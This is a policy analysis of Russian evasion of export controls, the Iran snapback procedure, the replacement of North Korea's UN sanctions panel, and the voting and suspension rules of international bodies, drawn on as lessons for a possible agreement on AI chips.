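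Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers have to add up what other countries report selling to it. On these figures, direct exports of priority goods from the coalition have almost disappeared. Russia's total imports of these goods fell to well under half the pre-war average soon after the invasion. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that they had still not returned to their pre-war level by July 2026, although Russia's arms factories needed more of them. China's share rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to around 75–85 per cent.

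How well Russia coped depended on who else made the product. In 2021 it imported about $20 million of tier 1 chips a month from the Netherlands, rising to $63 million in December, which looks like stockpiling. Hong Kong later became the largest source, but its sales barely make up for the lost Dutch sales alone, and Risinger and colleagues think some of its chips are Western products sold at a mark-up. For static converters, which change electric power from one form to another, Chinese firms had replaced nearly all of the coalition's sales by 2023. Russia replaced Western bearings and optical parts mostly with imports from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Machine tools were the only tier in which Russia's imports grew, and most now come from China.

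It is hard to measure how much of the old trade was rerouted through third countries. Risinger and Hilgenstock find little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union. Network equipment is the main exception, since exports from Sweden, Latvia and the United States to those countries rose. Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye buy so many of these goods for themselves that re-exports to Russia are hard to detect in the statistics.

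The reported figures are almost certainly too low. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's priority goods in 2023, publishes no product-level data. Individual customs records also suggest that other exporters, especially China and Hong Kong, report less than they sell. The KSE Institute cautions in its tracker for the third quarter of 2026 that official data may understate these imports.

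The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by Russia's trade minister of parallel imports, meaning branded goods that enter without the trademark owner's consent. He estimated them at $20.9 billion for January to November 2025, down 45 per cent in a year. But this figure includes consumer goods, and the government had removed some cosmetics and perfumes from the scheme, so the fall is weak evidence about chip imports.

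### Higher prices

Estimates of how much extra Russia pays range from less than 50 per cent to about 300 per cent, mainly because researchers compare different things. A study by a Bank of Finland research institute, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), measured how prices changed after 2021. Risinger and Hilgenstock compared the prices Russia paid with those other buyers paid at the same time.

| Estimate by | Comparison | Result |
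|---|---|---|
| Bank of Finland institute | Rise in Chinese prices for controlled goods, 2021–2024 | 87% for Russia, 9% for other buyers |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia and other customers pay China, 2025 | Russia pays about 300% more |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all its suppliers and what the rest of the world pays | Russia paid less than 50% more for most of the war |

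A premium of 300 per cent means Russia pays four times as much. But in 2021 it was already paying China more than other customers did, perhaps because it bought better or more expensive models, so the war doesn't explain the whole gap. The premium over world prices is much lower, partly because non-Chinese suppliers charge Russia little or nothing extra for some of the most heavily traded goods.

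The paper acknowledges how much its results depend on method. Its main estimate uses only shipments with an item count, about 76 per cent of the trade by value. The paper caps extreme prices, weights the average by quantity and makes no claim about cause. The premium over world prices also seems to have shrunk recently, and the paper does not explain why.

The Finnish study found that Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 per cent fewer, as reported in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Each bearing therefore cost about twice as much. The study also found that Turkish exporters had raised their prices for sanctioned goods by 25–55 per cent compared with other exports to Russia.

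Higher prices alone probably don't stop much weapons production, since electronics are a small part of a missile's cost and a government at war will pay for them. The fall in supply matters more, at least for goods China cannot replace.

Even there, Russia still gets some of what it needs. In July 2026 Risinger and Hilgenstock reported that Ukrainian authorities regularly found controlled components from Western companies in Russian weapons. Some may come from stocks that Russia built up before the invasion, and a small shipment can supply many weapons when each needs only a few parts. The finds prove that the controls leak, but neither they nor the trade figures can show how many more missiles Russia would have built without the controls.

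### After American policy changed

Wolf and Weinstein thought the allies had in effect created a new export control arrangement, but warned that its urgency could fade unless governments wrote the arrangement into their laws and budgets. SIPRI reports that Western arms embargoes on Russia did become less coordinated in 2025 because of a change in US policy. This is weaker evidence about electronics. Risinger and Hilgenstock still described the priority list as common to the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan in 2026.

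The EU added export controls in each of its 16th to 19th sanctions packages, all adopted in 2025, according to the KSE Institute's *2025 Year End Assessment* (2026). In April 2026 the Council of the EU tightened export restrictions on 60 more entities, some of them outside Russia. It also froze the assets of firms in countries such as Kazakhstan, China and the United Arab Emirates for supplying Russia with restricted goods, according to Covington's *EU Adopts Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2026).

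The EU announced two more sets of listings in November 2026. The first, on 16 November, covered 12 people and 101 entities in banking, finance and energy (Council of the EU, *Ukraine*, 2026), so it targeted Russia's money more than its technology. On 25 November the EU tightened export restrictions on 15 Russian entities linked to the arms industry. It also removed one entity that had given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia (The Brussels Times, *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026). That suggests a listing can change what a supplier does, though this is only one case.

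### Speed and coverage

The coalition agreed in weeks on restrictions that a regime would have needed years to adopt, and that a regime that included Russia could not have adopted at all. But the coalition had no control over China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, India, Türkiye or Kazakhstan.

However, the coalition gave up less coverage relative to the regimes than this suggests. India and Türkiye are members of Wassenaar, and Kazakhstan is an adherent of both the Australia Group and the MTCR, but firms in these countries still supplied Russia. Wassenaar leaves the decision on each sale to the exporting state, and its list doesn't cover many of the ordinary parts Russia was buying.

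American pressure on outsiders achieved more. In an average month of 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods, a group that includes navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. The United States had threatened in a December 2023 order to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and in July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to India's banking association to remind its members of the threat. By September, sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the American threat, though they think efforts by India and Russia to balance their trade also contributed.

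The EU can freeze a supplier's assets, but a foreign bank usually has more to fear from losing access to dollars. The coalition's influence outside its own members therefore depended heavily on the United States' willingness to threaten that loss. The coalition's direct controls depended much less on such threats when its members made nearly all of a product, as they do with advanced AI chips. These chips are also harder to smuggle in useful numbers, because a large data centre needs many thousands of expensive chips, while a missile needs only a handful of cheap components.

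## Two ways round a Security Council veto, over Iran and North Korea

The coalition of 2022 could move quickly because Russia had no vote in it, but its restrictions bound only the states that took part. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. However, its resolutions need nine votes from its fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto them. Russia can therefore block new UN sanctions, just as it blocks new entries on the Wassenaar list.

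Governments have found two partial ways round this veto. Negotiators wrote one into the UN resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, ten years before anyone used it successfully. Eleven governments improvised the other in 2024, after Russia closed the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

### A vote to keep sanctions off

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the EU. Six days later the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, under which UN sanctions would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps.

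If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The negotiators' answer was snapback, a procedure by which suspended sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them off. The text, which the UN (2015) published in full, sets out these steps:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of commitments.
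2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council doesn't adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.
4. The state that complained can stop the process within the 30 days by telling the Council that the problem is over.

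Normally the Council would vote on whether to impose sanctions, and Russia could veto them. Here it votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. Britain, France or the United States could each block the relief alone. Russia and China could save it only with nine votes and no veto from any of those three. Germany has no veto, but it could start the process.

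Russia accepted this in a resolution with an end date. Unless a government used snapback first, the remaining provisions would expire on 18 October 2025 and the Iranian nuclear issue would leave the Council's agenda. The resolution also protected contracts that companies had legitimately signed during the years of sanctions relief. Iran announced that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so a government that used snapback had to expect the deal to collapse.

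### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments and claimed that the thirty days had begun.

The United States based its case on the text of the resolution, which lists it by name among the "JCPOA participants". It argued that leaving a non-binding political deal could not cancel a right in a binding resolution. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, objected that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal.

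The Council's president declined to take the matter further, so the Council never voted on continuing the sanctions relief. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored the declaration. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The objectors' conclusion was sensible, because otherwise a state could leave an agreement and still end it for everyone else. But the resolution doesn't specify whether a state that leaves keeps its right to complain, and one more sentence in the 2015 text would have settled the question. The dispute also showed that an automatic procedure still depends on officials accepting that it has started.

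### Britain, France and Germany use snapback

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany sent their own notification. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, summarises their case in *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, was running thousands of advanced centrifuges and had cut back IAEA monitoring. Since the Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites that June, nobody could account for several hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is fairly close to weapons grade.

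The three governments had offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for this uranium and resumed talks with Washington. France dated Iran's breaches to 2019, so they had waited years to use snapback. It restored all the old sanctions together and could be used only once, which probably explains some of the delay. By late August they had little time left, because the resolution was due to expire in October and Russia would preside over the Council that month.

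South Korea, which held the Council presidency that month, introduced the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the UN record. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The Russian representative told the Council afterwards that there had been no snapback and that there would be none.

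The draft fell five votes short, so the Western powers didn't need their vetoes. Snapback mattered because it spared them a vote on new sanctions under the ordinary procedure. Nine votes are just enough to pass such sanctions, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed them.

The old sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, penalise work on ballistic missiles and ban arms deals with Iran, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). SIPRI notes that the arms embargo had been suspended since 2023.

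Iran, Russia and China had already called the notification "null and void" in a letter of 2 September. They argued that the three European governments had forfeited their rights by siding with the United States after it left the deal, keeping some of their own sanctions and failing to exhaust other remedies. Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes another isn't meeting its commitments.

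The British reading fits the text better. It is also consistent with the European position in 2020, because Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal. The complaint about skipped remedies has some merit, since states negotiate such steps for a reason. But if an alleged breach were enough to take away a state's right to complain, an accused state could always block a complaint by making an accusation of its own.

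### Sanctions without monitors

According to a UN record of June 2026, the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions on Iran to have applied again since 27 September 2025, and has restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees them. Russia and China maintain that Resolution 2231 simply expired in October 2025 and that the sanctions don't bind them.

Other governments seem to be applying at least some of them. The EU reinstated its own sanctions on 29 September. By June 2026 the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Governments would be unlikely to request exemptions for money they didn't consider frozen.

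The arms embargo is weaker, because Russia is a likely supplier and denies that the embargo exists. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, accuses Russia of providing Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The US went to war with Iran the following month, so the accusation calls for some caution, but the sale would be consistent with Russia's stated legal position.

The committee barely functions. It decides by consensus, and by June 2026 Russia and China had blocked its reports, an American update to the list and all eight experts the UN had proposed for its monitoring panel. The quarrel also kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its other committees that year. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Western governments tried again to revive the committee in September, a day after the IAEA's board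 had voted to refer Iran to the Council, and met the same opposition.

Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. Russia and China vetoed its renewal nine days earlier. Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel they closed had never had any members, because the Council could appoint them only by consensus.

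The result of each vote on Iran depended heavily on what the Council was voting on:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue sanctions relief, September 2025 | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions return |
| Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee, March 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting goes ahead |
| Hold another such meeting, June 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting goes ahead |
| Renew the expert panel, September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russia and China veto it |

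Permanent members can't veto procedural decisions such as holding a meeting, but they can veto the renewal of a panel, and snapback didn't change that. The negotiators of 2015 had reversed the veto for only one vote, and the old rules for administering the sanctions returned with the sanctions. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so Russia can paralyse it but can't end it by refusing to renew it.

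As the sanctions were about to return, the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments managed to recreate the panel. That test seems too strict because governments can freeze assets and refuse arms sales without a panel, and Britain still insists that every UN member must impose these measures (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). But the Council has lost its main independent source on who is breaking the rules. Liberia proposed in June 2026 that the Secretariat report to the Council in the meantime.

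Snapback hasn't brought back the inspectors either. The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since the strikes of June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, which makes it practically impossible to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war.

By October 2026, Washington was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). The team already monitoring sanctions on North Korea provided a model.

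### The panel that investigated Russia

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in ten resolutions between 2006 and 2017, all with Russian and Chinese support. In 2009 it created a Panel of Experts, which included Russian and Chinese nationals, to monitor the sanctions. The panel published 20 reports from 2010 to 2024.

In September 2023 North Korea began shipping ammunition to Russia for the war in Ukraine. The UN arms embargo forbids North Korea to export arms and other states to buy them. The panel investigated the shipments and included its findings in its last report. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate.

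Russia said the panel had come to serve Western interests. The eleven governments that later set up its replacement say Russia wanted to escape scrutiny. These governments are not neutral, but the timing supports their claim.

The panel closed at the end of April. That month three of its experts travelled to Ukraine to investigate a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January, and reportedly identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11.

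Russia ended the panel with one veto because the panel had to be renewed regularly. It couldn't end the sanctions that way, because they have no expiry date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

### Eleven governments and their intelligence

In October 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work.

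| | UN panel | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Security Council resolution, with regular renewals | Joint statement by eleven governments |
| Access | Information from UN members, and visits such as the one to Ukraine | Participants' own intelligence, open sources and outside researchers |
| Reports | 20 in 2010–2024 | Three by September 2026, each on one subject |
| Standing | Created by the Council and reported to it | Outside the UN, with no formal authority over other states |

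The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), found that North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, which Russia fired at Ukraine. Russian ships also carried up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 49 voyages. In return, Russia supplied air-defence equipment, including at least one Pantsir vehicle, and data that helped North Korea improve its missiles' guidance. More than 11,000 North Korean troops went to Russia late in 2024.

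Most of these figures come from "an MSMT participating state", which makes them hard for outsiders to check. Other evidence supports the general picture, though not every number. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated that Russian ships had delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds, but over a longer period and counting fewer types of ammunition. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined missile remains in Ukraine and found Korean characters on some parts. One missile had parts marked 113, which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. If so, the missile went from the factory to the front within months. In April 2025, Russia and North Korea themselves acknowledged the troop deployment.

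Relying on intelligence also has an advantage, because allies can presumably share with the team secrets they would have hesitated to give a UN panel with Russian and Chinese members.

The team's ability to gather information outside its member countries is more doubtful. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned it $450–800 million in 2025. Two years earlier, the UN panel had reported more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. The lower count of countries may reflect a real decline, stricter standards of evidence or poorer access. The estimate for China alone ranges from 20,000 to 70,000, so the team evidently has limited information there.

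The team warned 35 governments before it published that report and included replies that contained new information. This was fair to the countries concerned and probably helped the team's credibility, although North Korea still dismissed it as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

In October 2026 eleven countries and the EU issued a statement supporting the team's findings. They also welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). The team can't add anyone to the UN's own sanctions list, which the Security Council's North Korea committee still maintains. The committee amended one entry in November 2026 (Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718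 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026)).

In June 2026 a Seoul human rights group and a British research group reported that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered in the absence of UN oversight. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. The panel's closure may have helped the trade recover, but the panel had never stopped such trade. It had reported that North Korea exceeded its refined oil import limit every year from 2018. The bigger problem is that China and Russia, the two neighbours that could enforce the sanctions, don't want to.

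### What has to be agreed in advance

Snapback changed the legal obligations of every UN member, at least according to the Secretariat and most of the Council. No group of governments could have done that on its own afterwards. The monitoring team creates no obligations for anyone, but its founders didn't need Russia's consent, and Russia can't close it. Because the team had to be improvised, its first report came thirteen months after the panel closed.

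A safeguard like snapback can only be negotiated while the future adversary still wants the agreement. Russia accepted snapback in 2015 as part of a deal it supported, and for use against Iran. Russia would probably have resisted a clause that could bring back sanctions on itself.

The procedure was lopsided because any participant could complain about any other, but only the sanctions on Iran could return. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could have notified the Council of American non-performance, but doing so would have brought back the sanctions on Iran.

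An agreement on chips could apply the same kind of default to every member. After a complaint against one member, the others would stop supplying it with chips unless they voted to continue. The inspectors would need similar protection, with a mandate that runs until the members vote to end it.

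## Bodies that can outvote or suspend a member

Snapback reversed the effect of the veto, but only for one vote on one country. Many international bodies have no veto. They decide by majority and can suspend a member that breaks the rules. How well this works against a hostile member depends largely on the decision threshold, the number of members that must agree before the body can act.

### How many hostile members a threshold can tolerate

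Suppose a body has *n* members and needs *k* votes to act, and *h* of its members are hostile and vote together. The others can still decide without them only if enough members remain to reach the threshold:

*k* ≤ *n* − *h*

The hostile members cannot decide on their own only if they fall short of it:

*h* < *k*

A body can therefore have up to *n* − *k* hostile members without them being able to block its decisions, and up to *k* − 1 without them being able to make decisions by themselves. These two limits add up to *n* − 1, so lowering the threshold by one vote means the body can tolerate one more hostile member before its decisions can be blocked, but one fewer before it can be captured. The same arithmetic applies wherever several parties have to act together, for example when they hold shares of a cryptographic key.

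| Rule | Members | Votes needed | Hostile members tolerated before they can block | Hostile members tolerated before they can decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, consensus (the present rule) | 42 | 42 | 0 | 41 |
| Wassenaar, consensus minus one | 42 | 41 | 1 | 40 |
| NSG, consensus minus one | 48 | 47 | 1 | 46 |
| NSG, two-thirds | 48 | 32 | 16 | 31 |
| NSG, simple majority | 48 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

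Under "consensus minus one", a decision passes despite a single objection. That would be enough to overrule Russia at Wassenaar as long as none of the other 41 members sided with it. It would fail in the NSG, where Belarus also has a seat. A two-thirds rule there could overrule up to sixteen hostile members. Once half the members are hostile, any voting threshold lets them either block decisions or pass their own.

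The real margin is smaller because the formula assumes all other members vote yes. If the NSG used a two-thirds rule and Russia and Belarus voted no, a proposal would still fail if fifteen other governments had doubts about it.

A two-thirds rule at Wassenaar would require 28 votes. At least 32 members controlled quantum computers under their own laws by the end of 2025, so a proposal to add quantum computers to the list would probably have passed by then under that rule, even if Russia had voted against it. Its passage in 2023 is less certain, because hardly any members had adopted their own controls.

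### Yugoslavia's empty chair

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including Russia, the United States and Ukraine. It decides by consensus, but its ministers made an exception in January 1992, when it was still called the CSCE. According to the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992), the other members can overrule a state that is guilty of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They can only take political steps, such as declarations, that apply outside that state's territory.

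Members first used the exception on 12 May 1992 against Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998) describes the limited measure they began with, which was to take decisions about the war in Bosnia without Yugoslavia's consent until 30 June. In July they barred its delegates from all meetings. Yugoslavia complained, in a document that the United Nations published, that the CSCE was turning into "a forum for accusations and punishment".

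Yugoslavia lost its rights under the suspension, but it still received documents, and the other members expected it to respect its commitments and pay its share of the budget. It made no payments after 1994, and by August 1998 it owed about 13.3 million Austrian schillings. It also refused to let the organisation's monitoring missions continue in Kosovo and two other regions, so the members lost their observers in places where they feared the next war would start.

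The dispute then remained unresolved for years. In 1998 the OSCE wanted the missions restored before it lifted the suspension, while Belgrade wanted the suspension lifted first. Perry concluded that the suspension had "achieved little", except perhaps to give the OSCE the moral high ground. Yugoslavia returned on 7 November 2000, a month after its president, Slobodan Milošević, fell from power. According to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, members have never used the exception against any other state.

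The consensus-minus-one rule worked against Yugoslavia because, as the Security and Human Rights Monitor points out, it had no strong allies at the time. Russia has the support of Belarus, and Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* notes that the OSCE cannot expel a state that has even one other supporter. Excluding two hostile members from the consensus might get around Belarus, but Russia could then block its expulsion by finding one more supporter.

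Russia has used its veto in the OSCE heavily. In 2022 it ended the organization's monitoring mission in Ukraine and blocked Estonia as chair for 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The OSCE in Agony (Part One)*. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, reported that members settled on Malta at the last minute and that Russia and Belarus blocked the annual budget for the third time. But the Ukrainian news site h.ua reports that on 27 November 2026 members agreed on a budget for 2027, their second in a row after five years without one.

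A week later, OSCE members met in Lugano and failed to choose a chair for 2027. At the end of the meeting, a Swiss official warned that without a chair there would be "no more decisions and no more dialogue" (Ziegler, 2026, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*). The Missile Technology Control Regime also has difficulty finding a chair, but its last host stays on in the role.

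The International Crisis Group, which works to prevent conflicts, nevertheless advises Western governments not to seek Russia's suspension. It expects that Russia would then leave altogether, and that the other members would lose one of the few places outside the UN where they still talk to Moscow. This reasoning is good when a body exists mainly for dialogue, but much weaker when it shares technical secrets.

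### Chemical weapons and the two-thirds rule

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that bans these weapons. Its 193 members first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, the chair waits 24 hours and then calls a vote. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain.

In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Britain and other governments took the question to the OPCW, where Russia had a vote but no veto. On 27 June 2018 members voted 82 to 24, with Russia against, to let the OPCW identify the attackers itself. The proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes cast.

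The new investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. On 21 April 2021, members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation.

How the votes were counted mattered as much as the fraction required. Two-thirds of all 193 members would have been 129 votes, and both proposals would have fallen more than forty votes short. Many governments didn't want to defend Syria or vote against it, and a rule based on votes cast let them abstain without counting against the proposals. A chip agreement would probably have members like this too, since some governments would hesitate to offend a large supplier or customer.

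The treaty forbids the OPCW to expel a member, so Syria kept all its obligations, including the duty to admit inspectors, even after it lost its say in decisions. It continued to obstruct the inspectors despite the suspension. As in Yugoslavia, cooperation improved only after a change of government, when Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors back in.

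Russia lost influence at the OPCW by losing an election. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council handles much of its business between the annual conferences. In November 2023 Russia stood for re-election to the council and lost, while Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won seats from the same region. Nobody had to prove a violation or invoke a suspension clause. Russia remained a party to the treaty and kept its vote in the annual conference.

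Export control regimes have no elected council. If a new body had one, members could keep a hostile state out of its most sensitive work by electing another state instead. The founders would have to resist giving the largest powers permanent seats.

### Three weeks in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, and Russia joined it in 1996. Its statute lets the Committee of Ministers suspend a state for serious violations, ask it to withdraw and, if it refuses, declare that its membership has ended. Each step needs two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. The Council had 47 members in early 2022, so if all of them voted, a decision needed 32 votes and could pass with 15 members opposed.

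The Council of Europe had tried a milder penalty before. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Council's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. The delegation boycotted the assembly, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contributions, which were among the largest. Russian officials hinted that the country might leave. In June 2019 the assembly voted 118 to 62 to let the delegation back with full rights, although Russia still held Crimea.

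In 2022 the members acted much faster. The ministers suspended Russia's representation on 25 February, the day after the full-scale invasion began. On 15 March the assembly called for Russia's removal by 216 votes to none, and Russia announced its withdrawal the same day. Under the statute, the withdrawal would have taken effect only at the end of the year, but the ministers ended Russia's membership on 16 March.

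Much of the harm from Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe fell on people in Russia. The Council's European Court of Human Rights can still judge what Russia did before 16 September 2022, but nothing it has done since. About 17,000 applications against Russia were pending on that date. In June 2022 Russia passed a law against carrying out any judgment that took effect after 15 March. Before then, Russia had often ignored the court's more political rulings but had paid compensation in many ordinary cases.

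### North Korea leaves twice

The IAEA's board has 35 member governments and takes most decisions by simple majority. When the board found North Korea in breach of its commitments, North Korea responded by leaving the agency.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the board asked for access to two more sites, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to find it in breach and report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against.

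The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before the notice expired. In June 1994 the IAEA's board cut off most technical aid to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the agency. But it remained a party to the treaty, and under a deal with the United States that October, it let inspectors monitor its frozen reactor.

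That deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. The other parties have never agreed whether this was valid. On 12 February the IAEA board voted 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, to report North Korea to the Security Council again.

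China could be outvoted on the IAEA board but had a veto in the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions on North Korea until 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb that October. A majority rule is of limited use if one member can still veto action in the body that has to carry out the decision.

The board's votes alone do not explain North Korea's withdrawal. North Korea left soon after the board pressed it, but it had probably been hiding plutonium well before that, and a silent board would have left the hidden material where it was. The more useful lesson is about the treaty's three-month notice period, which gave other governments time to negotiate in 1993. They lost that time in 2003 because the treaty did not say whether a state could suspend its notice and resume it ten years later.

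### How often states leave, and who gets suspended

Political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have collected data on 488 exits from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. In an article in Good Authority, they count 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions, including a handful of permanent expulsions. About half of the states that withdrew later returned, as did almost 80 per cent of those suspended.

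These figures are a poor guide to a case like Russia's, even though they make suspension look like an effective form of pressure. Almost 70 per cent of the suspensions followed coups, rigged elections or similar setbacks to democracy. A state suspended for such reasons can often get back in by holding an election, and nobody regards it as a military threat in the meantime. Some organisations have also readmitted states that hadn't fully met the conditions for return.

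States with strong economies, plenty of oil or alliances with regional powers are also significantly less likely to be suspended. *Credible Commitments?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) examined suspensions between 1980 and 2010 and found that an organisation's voting rules and size also mattered, because they can create more opportunities to block the decision. That fits the threshold arithmetic, though the study covers only suspensions for breaking democratic commitments.

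*Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, an ongoing study by Burmester and von Borzyskowski, compares more than 90 bodies in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025. It finds that members' preferences and the institution's authority both shaped whether and how each body excluded Russia. A good voting rule therefore doesn't help much if members don't want to use it.

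Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report that states carry out only about one in ten threats to leave, and mostly use the threats to bargain for changes. Members who want to restrict a veto should therefore not give up as soon as someone threatens to leave. But the average is a poor guide to any particular threat, and North Korea carried out both of its own.

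If a state does leave, the organisation usually survives. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) studied 532 organisations and found no general link between withdrawals and an organisation's end. The risk did rise when founding members left. Surprisingly, withdrawals by economically powerful members were associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members then reformed the organisation or won the leaver back.

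The authors think a founding member's exit from Wassenaar does damage because it takes leadership and legitimacy with it. Although Russia is a founding member, it provides little of either to the other members today, so removing it would be much less worrying than an American departure.

The study also sets a low bar for survival. It counts an organisation as surviving until it has gone ten years without a plenary, lost its secretariat or shrunk below three members. The export control regimes aren't in the data, because the study includes only organisations with a founding treaty and a secretariat of their own. If they were, the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seems to have held no plenary since 2023, could stay idle until 2033 and still pass the first test.

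Research has found that organisations have suspended members even when their charters contained no procedure for it. Wassenaar's lack of an expulsion clause may therefore be less of an obstacle than it looks, and its consensus rule may be more of one.

### The price of giving up the veto

The states whose membership matters most have the least reason to accept majority voting. A government that supplies much of the world's technology can protect its interests fairly well on its own, so it will hesitate to join a body that can overrule it. States that do join such bodies often want a way out, and founders have written exit clauses more often into organisations that decide by majority or weighted votes than into those that decide unanimously. An agreement that drops the veto may therefore have to make leaving easier, which is awkward if the main worry is a member leaving with what it has learned.

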